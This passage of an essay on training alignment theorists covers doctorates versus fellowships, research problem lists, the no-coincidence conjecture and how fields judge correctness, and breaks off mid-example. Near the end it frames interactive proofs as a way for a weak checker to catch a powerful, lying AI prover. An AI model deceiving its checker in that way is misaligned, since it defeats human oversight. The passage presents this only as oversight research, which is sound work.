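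The example also assumes that the fellow never improves. A fellow who reached 2 units a year after ten years would end the long case only 2.5 units behind, the same gap as if AI had taken over. Such improvement is quite plausible, since people learn on the job. One commenter on Gleave's post thought five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most doctorates, and probably somewhat better. But if graduates also produce no more than 1 unit a year, they never catch up. No study settles the size of the gap in yearly output, so an entrant's answer may depend mainly on a guess.

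The break-even deadline rises from 7.5 years to 8.9 if the doctorate takes 5.8 years, the median in mathematics, and to 10.9 if it takes seven years, the median in philosophy and religious studies.

Useful work during the doctorate makes a large difference. At 0.6 units a year, the student trails the fellow by only 0.2 units in the short case, and work in that case would have to count 70 times as much to reverse the order. For someone who wants to work on alignment theory, the choice of thesis topic and supervisor may therefore matter more than whether AGI comes in 2035 or 2040. The fellow's two units in the short case are also doubtful, because Kidd thinks many newcomers lack the skills or experience to achieve much if AI arrives soon. A fellow who produced half as much would finish 0.1 units ahead of the doctoral student.

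Early work may still be worth more than late work. A commenter on Lawsen's post argued that each extra person adds less as the field grows, and that some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people can't do in one year what ten people do in ten. He estimated that a year of work now is worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work a decade later. Suppose the value of work in our example falls at a steady rate over the decade. If early work is worth 3 times as much, the doctoral student still leads, by 5.2 units to 4.4. If it is worth 10 times as much, the fellow leads by 2.3 to 2.1. The fellow overtakes the student at a ratio of about 6, which is within the commenter's range, so his objection is serious.

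Lawsen replied that a doctorate mostly replaces someone's least experienced years of work, and that research done just before AGI can draw on a better understanding of what AGI will look like. Lawsen added that research leads may become more valuable as more junior researchers who need direction join the field. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that if AI automates its own research soon, the safety community will probably have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.

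Enrolling also doesn't commit anyone to five years. As Lawsen pointed out, leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, though someone who waits for AGI to arrive before leaving has waited too long. Before enrolling, the former student who wrote *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* planned to review the choice later and be ready to leave, and is glad to have done so. A commenter there noted that students can also attend fellowships during a doctorate. The calculation changes a lot for people already enrolled. A student with two years left, who would otherwise follow the fellow's path from the start, does better by staying if the deadline is more than 2.4 years away.

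The forecasts are too uncertain to justify a general rule for or against doctorates. A doctorate is a good choice for someone who can write the thesis on alignment under an attentive supervisor and who reviews the decision every year. Spending five years on an unrelated topic in the hope of switching afterwards is a poor choice, unless the student is fairly confident that AI will take longer than most of the forecasters above expect.

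### Will people still need to pose the problems?

So far we have assumed that the skills a doctorate teaches will stay useful until the deadline. AI systems are now solving many open mathematical problems, so the ability to solve problems posed by others may lose its value first. AFFINE's organisers expect a shortage of people who can find the right questions. OpenAI's figures on its own researchers give this some support. Between January and August 2026, the researchers gave coding agents more work at every stage of AI research, but the agents still rarely did high-level planning, Help Net Security reports.

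People may not keep this advantage for long. Forecasters call the ability to choose promising ideas research taste, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to acquire it too. In the version of their model that matches METR's estimate, AI typically reaches the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. They inferred this from the speed of progress and did not test any system's taste directly. Machine learning experiments also give fast feedback, which should make taste in choosing them easier to train than the ability to see that a definition of agency fails to capture the concept.

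The case for long training seems stronger if people stay better than AI at posing and judging for some years, since Gleave's five years are mostly about learning these two skills. But AI may also make them quicker to learn. The student in the previous section spent nine weeks finding out that her proof failed. If AI cut that to a few days, she could practise the harder step, working out what the counterexample meant, about three times in the same 13 weeks. She would still have to write some proofs herself. Gleave warns that people who want only to have ideas rarely succeed in a technical field, and the student needs to be able to recognise a weak step in an AI system's proof.

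So a programme could probably spend less time on technique, but it should not cut the time students spend choosing problems and defending their choices to a mentor. It also shouldn't assume that a doctorate provides much of this practice. Gleave says that doctorates do very little to teach students whether a result matters for safety. The commenter with the doctorate in a neighbouring field guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. If this one person's impression is even roughly right, a five-year doctorate includes less than three weeks of such training.

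## Finding problems a newcomer can work on

Students with little practice at choosing problems depend on ones that other people have found. A supervisor in mathematics can usually offer a beginner several, but a mentor in alignment theory may have to invent one. A fellow can then spend three weeks of a ten-week fellowship discovering that the problem is too vague to solve.

### What a mathematical list contains

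The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a public website. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site had 1,217 problems in September, 652 of them unsolved.

Problem 1 on the site is about sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. The problem is to find how small the largest member can be in such a set of *n* numbers. Erdős conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. He and Leo Moser proved a weaker bound, in which the fraction may shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, and Erdős offered $500 to anyone who settled the conjecture.

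A student who takes up this problem gets a precise statement that a beginner can test by hand on small sets. The bound is a partial result that shows how much remains to be proved, and the prize roughly indicates how hard the problem is. The student also has an audience, because combinatorialists have cared about the question for decades.

Some entries offer less. When OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he knows of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that GPT-5 had found published work he had missed. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose answers may have no wider implications. A supervisor therefore still has to choose among the entries.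 Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another list, which sorts unsolved problems into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the list to test AI systems, but a student could use the tiers too.

Low-dimensional topology, which studies spaces of up to four dimensions, has a list of open problems that Rob Kirby first published in 1978. Many topologists contributed problems, and an edition from the 1990s added notes on what people had proved since. The notes save a student from repeating old work. The list also makes results easier to explain, since other topologists already have some idea why a problem on it matters.

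### How philosophy hands problems on

Philosophy has no list of the same standing. Its students find problems in papers that answer other papers. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page attack on the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. A natural repair is to require that the belief not rest on a false assumption, such as that the clock is working. Alvin Goldman later described a driver who sees the only real barn in a district full of fake ones. The driver seems to assume nothing false, but arguably he still doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

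A student who reads this exchange finds a precisely stated problem and a record of failed attempts to fix it. She also gets readers, since the people she criticises may referee her paper. She doesn't learn how hard the problem is or whether a satisfactory definition exists.

The dispute over the shutdown theorem already works like this. A student could defend Thornley's sixth assumption, or look for a weaker one that gives the same conclusion, without anyone having put the question on a list of problems. So a programme that admits philosophers could assign a few good exchanges instead of such a list, if it can find papers whose authors answer each other.

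### Alignment's lists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published an agenda for agent foundations in 2014. One of its questions was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, such as claims about a distant digit of π. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave an answer in 2016. They treated probabilities as prices and described an algorithm whose prices no efficient trader can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it was an advance on the question.

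In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Garrabrant reorganised the questions around an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In one example, an agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It looks for a proof of what it would get from each choice and takes the better one. If it finds a proof that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, it takes the $5. Since it never takes the $10, the claim "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in the logician's sense, where a conditional with a false first half always counts as true. A theorem by Martin Löb shows that such an agent can find this proof.

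A beginner can understand the puzzle in an afternoon and work on it for months. But many of the questions in *Embedded Agency* describe a confusion, and it is hard to tell what would count as an answer. The audience has also changed, because MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024 and its agent foundations researchers left. Some of them continued the work elsewhere, but a newcomer who reads the 2018 text has to find out for herself what people have tried since.

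Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she also began publishing in 2018, is more exact. Its aim is to prove theorems about learning agents, such as limits on an agent's regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the reward the best policy would have gotten. Standard theorems often assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world correctly, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than its world. Kosoy and a collaborator developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid this assumption. Roughly, the agent works with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst case in each set. The agenda gives a student precise statements and many partial results. But she must learn a lot of unfamiliar mathematics before she can attempt anything, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether her result matters.

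The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks questions that outsiders can approach more easily. Aaronson learned one of them from ARC's Eric Neyman. In it, a model's training data is a long string of bits, and the trained model is a much shorter string computed from that data. Some facts about the model may be easy to compute from the training data but hard to compute from the model alone. The question is whether there is a digest of the data, about as short as the model, that also makes those facts easy to compute. Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption, in which nobody knows how to compute a suitable digest without factoring a very large number. A complexity theorist can work on this question without accepting any particular theory of agency.

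The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sorts the research agenda of its Alignment Project by discipline, so an economist can start with questions that look like economics. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first grants, so the agenda has readers. UK AISI staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans, which is useful to people who can already write a research proposal. The funded projects range from the economics of incentives to methods of training neural networks, and few are projects a beginner could finish in ten weeks.

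These agendas are weakest at showing how hard each problem is. A student can't easily tell which questions should take two weeks and which ones everyone who tried has failed to answer. Mentors could add difficulty estimates with little effort, even if they often guessed wrong.

For now, many fellows rely on their mentor for problems, instead of a list. In one MATS stream on questions close to ARC's, the mentor discusses a few projects with each fellow, gives them time to try each problem, and expects them to be working almost entirely on one by the third week. The mentor also prefers fellows who can do productive research without formal problem statements. This preference is reasonable, but it favours people who already have a skill that others come to a fellowship to learn.

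### The no-coincidence conjecture

One of ARC's questions has already led to a project of the right size for a student. The question starts from the idea that if something extremely unlikely is true of a circuit, there should be a reason for it that somebody could write down and check.

A circuit is a sequence of simple logical operations on bits. A circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits is reversible if it never sends two inputs to the same output. Does a random reversible circuit of this kind send any input ending in *n* zeros to an output ending in *n* zeros? If *n* is 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs ending in ten zeros, or about a million. A random output ends in ten zeros about once in 1,024 times, so a typical circuit sends about 1,024 of those inputs to outputs that also end in ten zeros. If the outputs were independent, the chance that a circuit had no such inputs would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

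Suppose a circuit has a rare property: it never shows a particular behavior on any input. An engineer can't confirm this by trying every input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. The no-coincidence conjecture claims that a program can check the circuit with the help of a short explanation, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The program would accept some explanation for every circuit with the property, but none for 99% of random circuits.

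The program may accept a circuit that lacks the property, as long as such mistakes are possible for at most 1% of random circuits, so an explanation doesn't have to be a proof. The conjecture claims only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) explains that the conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviour leaves a structure researchers could detect inside an AI system. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and AI models may contain some. Paul Christiano, who posed the question, expects the conjecture to hold. Aaronson is sceptical and suspects that circuits with the property usually have it for some inscrutable reason.

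### A smaller theorem on the way

Aaronson worked on the question with John Dunbar, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, but they didn't settle it. Christiano had stated it for reversible circuits because random neural networks were hard to handle, so Dunbar and Aaronson asked which random networks the question makes sense for.

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each sum. Dunbar and Aaronson chose the weights at random from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In their version of the rare property, the network never produces an output whose entries are all negative.

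This property is rare only if different inputs give nearly independent outputs. If a network gives almost the same output for every input, that output is very unlikely to be all negative, so nearly every such network has the property and there is no coincidence to explain.

Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and satisfies

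E[σ(*z*)] = 0, where *z* is a standard Gaussian variable.

In words, the function must average zero when its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

The proof follows the correlation *k* between the network's values for two inputs. After one more layer, the correlation becomes

*C*(*k*) = E[σ(*z*₁)σ(*z*₂)] / E[σ(*z*)²],

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation *k*. If *k* is 0, the two variables are independent, and the formula reduces to *C*(0) = (E[σ(*z*)])² / E[σ(*z*)²]. A function with a nonzero mean therefore makes two uncorrelated inputs correlated after a single layer.

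A function with mean zero avoids this, but the proof must also show that existing correlation decays. Dunbar and Aaronson write σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian variables. *C*(*k*) then becomes a weighted average of 1, *k*, *k*², *k*³ and so on. The weight on 1 is *C*(0), which is zero when the mean is zero. If *k* lies between 0 and 1, *k*² and higher powers are smaller than *k*. A nonlinear function puts some weight on those powers, so the correlation shrinks at every layer.

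The popular activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so it fails the condition, but subtracting that constant fixes it. The function tanh passes because its positive and negative values cancel. The formula gives these correlations for two inputs that start at 0.5:

| Further layers | ReLU | ReLU minus its mean |
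|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

With plain ReLU, the correlation climbs towards 1, and the network ends up treating all inputs alike.

The theorem relies on an approximation from a 2022 textbook, and for most activation functions the network's width may have to grow exponentially with its depth. For networks of ordinary size, the theorem also guarantees much less independence between outputs than random reversible circuits have.

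Dunbar and Aaronson end with a version of the conjecture for tanh networks, and its details need correcting. Its inputs have *n* entries, each 1 or −1, and its outputs are *n* numbers. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of all-negative outputs is one. If the outputs behave as though they were independent, about 37% of networks have none, and a checking program can't accept all of those and still reject 99% of networks. In his post about the work, Aaronson makes the inputs twice as long, which raises the expected number to 2ⁿ and makes networks with no all-negative outputs rare. Finding the problem takes one multiplication, and checking whether a formal statement is accidentally trivial is a good exercise for a newcomer.

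This project was manageable because somebody else had asked the large question and the missing step was visible. The tools were in a textbook, and a colleague pointed the two to the relevant parts. The theorem is also useful whether or not the conjecture is true. A mentor could look for similar projects by taking a large conjecture and asking what must be true for it to make sense in the case people care about.

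### Does a list settle the framing too early?

Alignment is preparadigmatic, meaning researchers don't yet agree on its basic concepts, problems and standards. A list of problems made now will favour questions that can be stated in existing mathematics, and students who learn the field from it may never ask whether those are the right questions. For example, the no-coincidence conjecture concerns random circuits, but developers train their networks. Training could make a dangerous behaviour common, and explaining unlikely events might then help little. Similarly, Garrabrant and colleagues largely answered MIRI's question about unproved mathematical claims, but companies then built powerful AI by methods that hardly depend on the answer.

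Refusing to provide a list also has drawbacks, because a student without a problem can easily drift. Refine gave five people three months to develop their own agendas, and none produced a radically different one. Even Aaronson, with decades of experience in theory, asks people in alignment to send his group well-posed problems. A newcomer with neither his experience nor a problem can't easily tell whether their confusion is useful or a waste of time.

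For a first project, drifting seems the worse risk. Dunbar could prove his theorem without accepting that random networks are the right model of dangerous AI, and he was free to work on something else afterwards. The objection is stronger if a student spends years on one list, or if every programme teaches from the same one. Mentors can reduce the danger by writing beside each question what its formal version leaves out. They can also ask a fellow who has finished a problem to write the best case that it was the wrong problem, which is much easier after working on it.

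### When AI can solve the listed problems

A precise question is also easy to give to an AI system. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he thought especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. In September, Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and required answers to be machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

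With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. One was Erdős's conjecture about sets with distinct subset sums, which it disproved in two of four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, so Epoch AI reasonably concluded that such breakthroughs were real but fairly uncommon.

That conclusion soon needed revising, because by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they contain 372 families of related results from a test on roughly 4,000 problems, and that nobody had independently verified the claims. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that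 about 42% of the main results had machine-checked versions. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and revised 14 others. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

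The largest claim came later, on 20 November, when a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* explains that people will need a long time to check the proof because it is about 250,000 pages long.

Beginners don't usually work on famous conjectures, so the results on more modest problems matter more to a supervisor. A project called First Proof tests AI on unpublished research problems, with expert mathematicians marking the answers. In February the best systems could solve only a few. Their success rate had reached 60% to 70% by June and 90% by October, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*

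*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes how AI affects first research projects. Papers in combinatorics often introduce a new quantity and raise more questions about it than their authors have time to explore. Some turn out to be fairly easy, and these used to make excellent first problems. Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro several such problems from a paper by Mel Nathanson. One was to determine how large the numbers in a set of *k* integers must be if the set and its pairwise sums are to have prescribed sizes. Nathanson had a bound that grew exponentially with *k*. The model found a quadratic bound, which is the best possible, in 17 minutes.

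For sums of more than two numbers, the model started from work by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, and replaced an exponential bound with a polynomial one in under two hours. Rajagopal said he would have been very proud to find the main idea after a week or two. Gowers, who contributed no mathematics, compared the result to a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctorate in combinatorics. He concluded that a supervisor can no longer start a student on a gentle problem, because a newcomer must now prove something that AI can't.

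Gowers added two qualifications. Students can use AI too, so they only need to do something AI could not have done alone. And combinatorialists usually start from a question, whereas researchers in some other areas start from a set of ideas and see where they lead, which requires a sense of what is interesting. Gowers didn't know how good AI would be at that. Much of agent foundations is closer to this second way of working, so AI may be unable to solve its problems for a while, though he expected his comments to go out of date within months.

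Students also face more competition once they publish. Soon after the young mathematician Stadlmann published a result on gaps between prime numbers, several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Terence Tao was relieved that she had published first, according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*.

Students may also lose something when they don't struggle with a hard problem themselves. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a batch of results in August, one of which settled a question that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on the subject as a graduate student. He learned a lot of mathematics and, most importantly to him, that he could solve hard problems that people cared about. He presumes that the new proof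 is correct, but doesn't yet understand why anyone would have thought of its approach.

Explaining such a proof could be a student's project. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that graduate education rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and less on papers alone. An alignment programme could do this immediately, since a mentor can find out in an hour whether a fellow understands a proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

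The change also affects which problems belong on an alignment list. Once someone had stated Dunbar and Aaronson's question precisely, a current model could quite possibly prove the theorem. A fellow would still learn from proving it herself, as students learn from exercises with known answers. For her own project, though, the mentor might give her only the conjecture about circuits and ask what would have to change for neural networks. An AI system could do some of the algebra, but she would first have to notice that ReLU makes the question pointless.

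## Judging whether theoretical work is correct

Suppose the fellow does notice, and proves a theorem about the networks for which the question makes sense. Her mentor has to judge the theorem, and other experts could disagree with the mentor about three separate things.

- Truth: whether the theorem holds or, in philosophy, whether the conclusion is right.
- Competence: whether the argument is well made. A reader can reject a conclusion and still think that the author argued well for it.
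- Importance: whether the question was worth answering.

A number theorist might accept a proof as correct within an hour and still see no point in it. Mathematics, philosophy and alignment theory differ in how much their researchers agree on whether work is correct and on whether it is worthwhile.

| Field | Truth | Competence | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nearly always, given time | Yes | Mostly within a specialism |
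| Philosophy | Rarely on large questions | Probably, but the evidence is thin | Mostly within a specialism |
| Alignment theory | Yes for proofs, no for what they imply about AI | In part | No |

### How mathematicians settle a proof

A mathematical proof is supposed to lead from agreed axioms to its conclusion by steps that any trained reader can follow. Nobody writes out every step, so readers look hardest at the places where they expect trouble, try the theorem on cases they already understand, and ask the author about anything they can't fill in. This usually works well. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, a colleague's questions exposed a gap within months. Wiles accepted that the gap was real, and he and Richard Taylor repaired the proof the next year.

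Expert checking worked much less well for a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns two whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor, and their sum *c*. Roughly, it says that *c* rarely exceeds by much the product of the different primes that divide any of the three numbers. That product is usually larger than *c*, but for 1 + 8 = 9 it is only 2 × 3 = 6. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of more than 500 pages, written in a theory of his own that few people could read. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in 2018 and concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 had a gap that no small change could fix. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating separate copies of an object as the same. In 2021 a journal published by his own institute printed the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision.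 Most number theorists outside his circle remained unconvinced.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the conjecture matters and that a proof must have no gaps. Mathematicians normally end an argument by pointing to the faulty step, but here the two sides had found the step in question and still disagreed about it for years.

Mathematicians can also agree on something false. Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in 1991. Seven years later Carlos Simpson argued that it couldn't be true, but he didn't find the mistake in their proof, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. He concluded that experts seldom check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument looks like others they know to be sound. He spent much of his later career working on ways to check proofs by computer.

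People who all accept a proof can still disagree about what it settled. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms can neither refute it nor prove it. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) asked philosophers whether the question still has a definite answer. Of those who gave a view, 38% said yes and 29% said no.

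### What philosophers disagree about

The question about the continuum hypothesis was one of 100 in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 completed it, about 80% of whom worked in the analytic tradition. The figures below count everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and some questions allowed more than one answer.

| Question | Most popular answer | Next |
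|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 80% | No, only minds or ideas exist, 7% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes, 59% | No, and we have free will, 19% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |
| What is the basis of ethics? | Virtue, 37% | Duty, 32% |
| Newcomb's problem: take both boxes or one? | Both, 39% | One, 31% |

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very good predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. The puzzle matters to agent foundations because an AI system may deal with people or programs that can predict what it will do. After half a century of argument, neither taking one box nor taking both has majority support.

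The survey also repeated 30 questions from 2009. Among people who answered both times, most positions gained or lost less than 2 percentage points relative to their rivals. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. It is weaker support than it looks, because these are net changes, in which people who moved in opposite directions cancel out.

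Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions far less than scientists and mathematicians have. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 introduction to philosophy has an answer that everybody accepts. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert wanted problems that were hard but within reach, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had lasted for centuries. But the gap is wide enough that a fairer choice of problems would probably not close it.

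Chalmers explains the gap by noting that a philosopher can usually reject a premise without giving up much, whereas a mathematician who rejects an axiom to escape a theorem has to give up a great deal. Suppose someone argues that if the mind is physical, then a perfect digital copy of your brain would be you. One reader concludes that the copy would be you, and another that the mind is not physical. Each side learns what else it has to believe and abandons the crude versions of its view, so the disagreement becomes more sophisticated.

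Chalmers thinks philosophers do converge on smaller claims, especially negative ones, and his first example is that knowledge is not justified true belief. The later survey casts some doubt on this, because 24% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that it is, decades after Gettier's counterexamples. Some may have meant that the definition is close enough for most purposes. Even so, a student who wants settled results to practise on will find fewer than she might expect.

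### Is agreement on competence enough?

Philosophy departments train researchers anyway, so they may rely instead on agreement about what counts as competent work. Chalmers describes a standard that would make such agreement possible, which he calls dialectical power. An argument has it if its premises have some support that doesn't depend on the conclusion, so that it might sway an undecided reader even though a committed opponent will deny a premise. He says philosophers often use this standard to agree that an argument is good while disagreeing about whether it succeeds. Thornley's shutdown theorem would meet this standard.

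About 70% of respondents to the survey thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. An examiner who holds this view can pass a thesis without being convinced by it.

Other answers fit less well. Asked which methods are most useful, 71% of respondents chose conceptual analysis, but 50% favoured relying on intuitions about cases and 29% rejected it. On experimental philosophy, which tests such intuitions with surveys, 33% were in favour and 36% against. A supervisor who distrusts intuitions will presumably see less merit in a new Gettier case than one who relies on them. Respondents also disagreed about logic more than an outsider might guess, with 26% favouring some non-classical logic. That probably matters less for training, because a critic of classical logic can still tell whether a student has followed its rules.

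Direct evidence on how philosophers judge one another is scarce. *Peering behind the curtain of peer review* (Berkowitz, 2009) describes a study by the sociologist Michèle Lamont of 12 panels that awarded research funding in five American competitions. Historians largely agreed with each other about which projects deserved money, and so did economists. Scholars of English, anthropology and political science disagreed among themselves about what excellence was. Lamont called philosophy a "problem discipline" because philosophers don't think outsiders can evaluate their work, but that isn't evidence about whether philosophers agree among themselves.

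Lamont (2009), in *Disciplinary pecking order, what defines theory, what is a philosopher*, attributes economists' agreement to mathematical formalism and historians' agreement to a shared sense of good craftsmanship. The historians are the more useful case because they show that a field can agree on competence without proofs. But historians can check a claim against archival documents, and philosophers have no equivalent record to consult.

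In the discussion below Lamont's post, the philosopher Chris Bertram wrote that analytic philosophers on opposite sides of a deep dispute can see that they are doing the same kind of thing. He added that he would struggle to explain how it differs from what theorists in literature departments do. If he is right, philosophers share a standard that they can apply better than they can state. A student could learn such a standard by having their work corrected for years, but would struggle to learn it from a written guide.

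The claim that philosophy trains people well is also somewhat circular, because the people who make it are mostly philosophers, and they don't accept other judges. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) raises a worry from inside the discipline that many philosophers spend years trying to publish on narrow questions for very few readers. This can happen even when philosophers agree that the papers are competent.

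Agreement on competence is probably enough to teach someone to argue well, but not to decide whether anyone should rely on their conclusions. A philosopher who skilfully defends the wrong theory of knowledge does little harm, but a skilful, mistaken argument is a much bigger problem when a developer relies on it to train a powerful AI system.

### Something outside yourself

This is roughly why Aaronson kept away from alignment for years. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) wrote that progress in science generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong". In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast about alignment research, he compared three fields. Quantum computing had almost no large experiments until recently, but theorists knew exactly what a quantum computer was and could prove things about it. Deep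 learning has hardly any theory that explains its success, but researchers can test their ideas by experiment. For decades, he said, alignment had neither a clear mathematical theory nor experiments that could test ideas.

Aaronson's remedy is to work on a piece of the problem for which one of the two exists. He chose watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that somebody with the key can later tell where the text came from. Its goal is clear enough for a theorem, but the choice reopened the question of whether the work was important. In weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, would praise the progress and then ask how to define mathematically what it means for an AI to love humanity, on which Aaronson had nothing to report.

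Sutskever's question is typical of a preparadigmatic field. The term comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who noticed that before Newton, each writer on light had to start again from the foundations because there was no body of work they all accepted. Kuhn thought students learn a science less from its stated rules than from exemplars, which are problems that everyone in the field agrees were solved well. A physics student, for example, learns to treat a new system as a kind of pendulum. Alignment theorists have few exemplars in common, so one mentor may think a regret bound is a model of good work while another thinks it answers a question nobody should ask, and a third person may be unable to show that either is mistaken.

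The history of computing suggests that Aaronson's demand does not rule out work on basic concepts altogether. Before 1936 there was no agreed definition of what it means to calculate something by following rules. Alonzo Church proposed one, which Gödel found unconvincing. Alan Turing reached another by analysing what a person does with pencil, paper and a fixed list of instructions, and his analysis persuaded Gödel. Neither man had data or an existing theory to test his definition against, but the two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. This agreement served as an outside check because the two men had started from different places.

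Aaronson told Filan that a mathematician of the 1700s would have thought it hopeless to define what a proof is, but logicians later did it. He hopes somebody will do the same for explanation but sees why it is harder. A pebble falls because spacetime is curved, because it is near the Earth and because he let go of it, and which of these counts as the explanation depends on why someone is asking. Successes like the definition of proof are picked out in hindsight, and for most proposed definitions, nobody arrives at an equivalent one independently. Still, a mentor whose fellow has a new definition of agency can ask whether anyone has reached an equivalent one from a different starting point.

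### A correct theorem that misses the question

A theorist can use mathematics to check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is about the right thing. For example, when OpenAI's alignment team recruited Aaronson in 2022, it was interested in how a weak but honest checker, such as a person, could force a powerful and untrustworthy AI to tell the truth.

Complexity theorists solved a version of this problem in 1990. Their theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For any such problem, a fast checker can verify the answer by asking random questions of an all-powerful prover who may lie. Aaronson illustrates this with a superintelligent alien that convinces us, in a short conversation, that White can always win at chess.

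A small example shows how the method works. Let *x* and *y* each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Three of the four combinations make "*x* or *y*" true. Suppose the prover claims that all four do.

1. The checker turns the logic into arithmetic with the polynomial *P*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, which equals 1 when "*x* or *y*" is true and 0 when it is false. The number of true combinations is the sum of *P* over all four. To keep numbers small, both parties keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.
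2. The checker asks for *g*(*x*) = *P*(*x*, 0) + *P*(*x*, 1) as a polynomial in *x*. The honest answer is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. A prover who has claimed 4 must send something else, such as 2*x* + 1.
3. The checker picks a random number, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 15 there, and the true value is 8. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one choice in 101 would have hidden the lie.
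4. The checker asks for *P*(7, *y*) as a polynomial in *y*. The honest answer is 7 − 6*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The prover needs 15, so it lies again and sends 7 + *y*.
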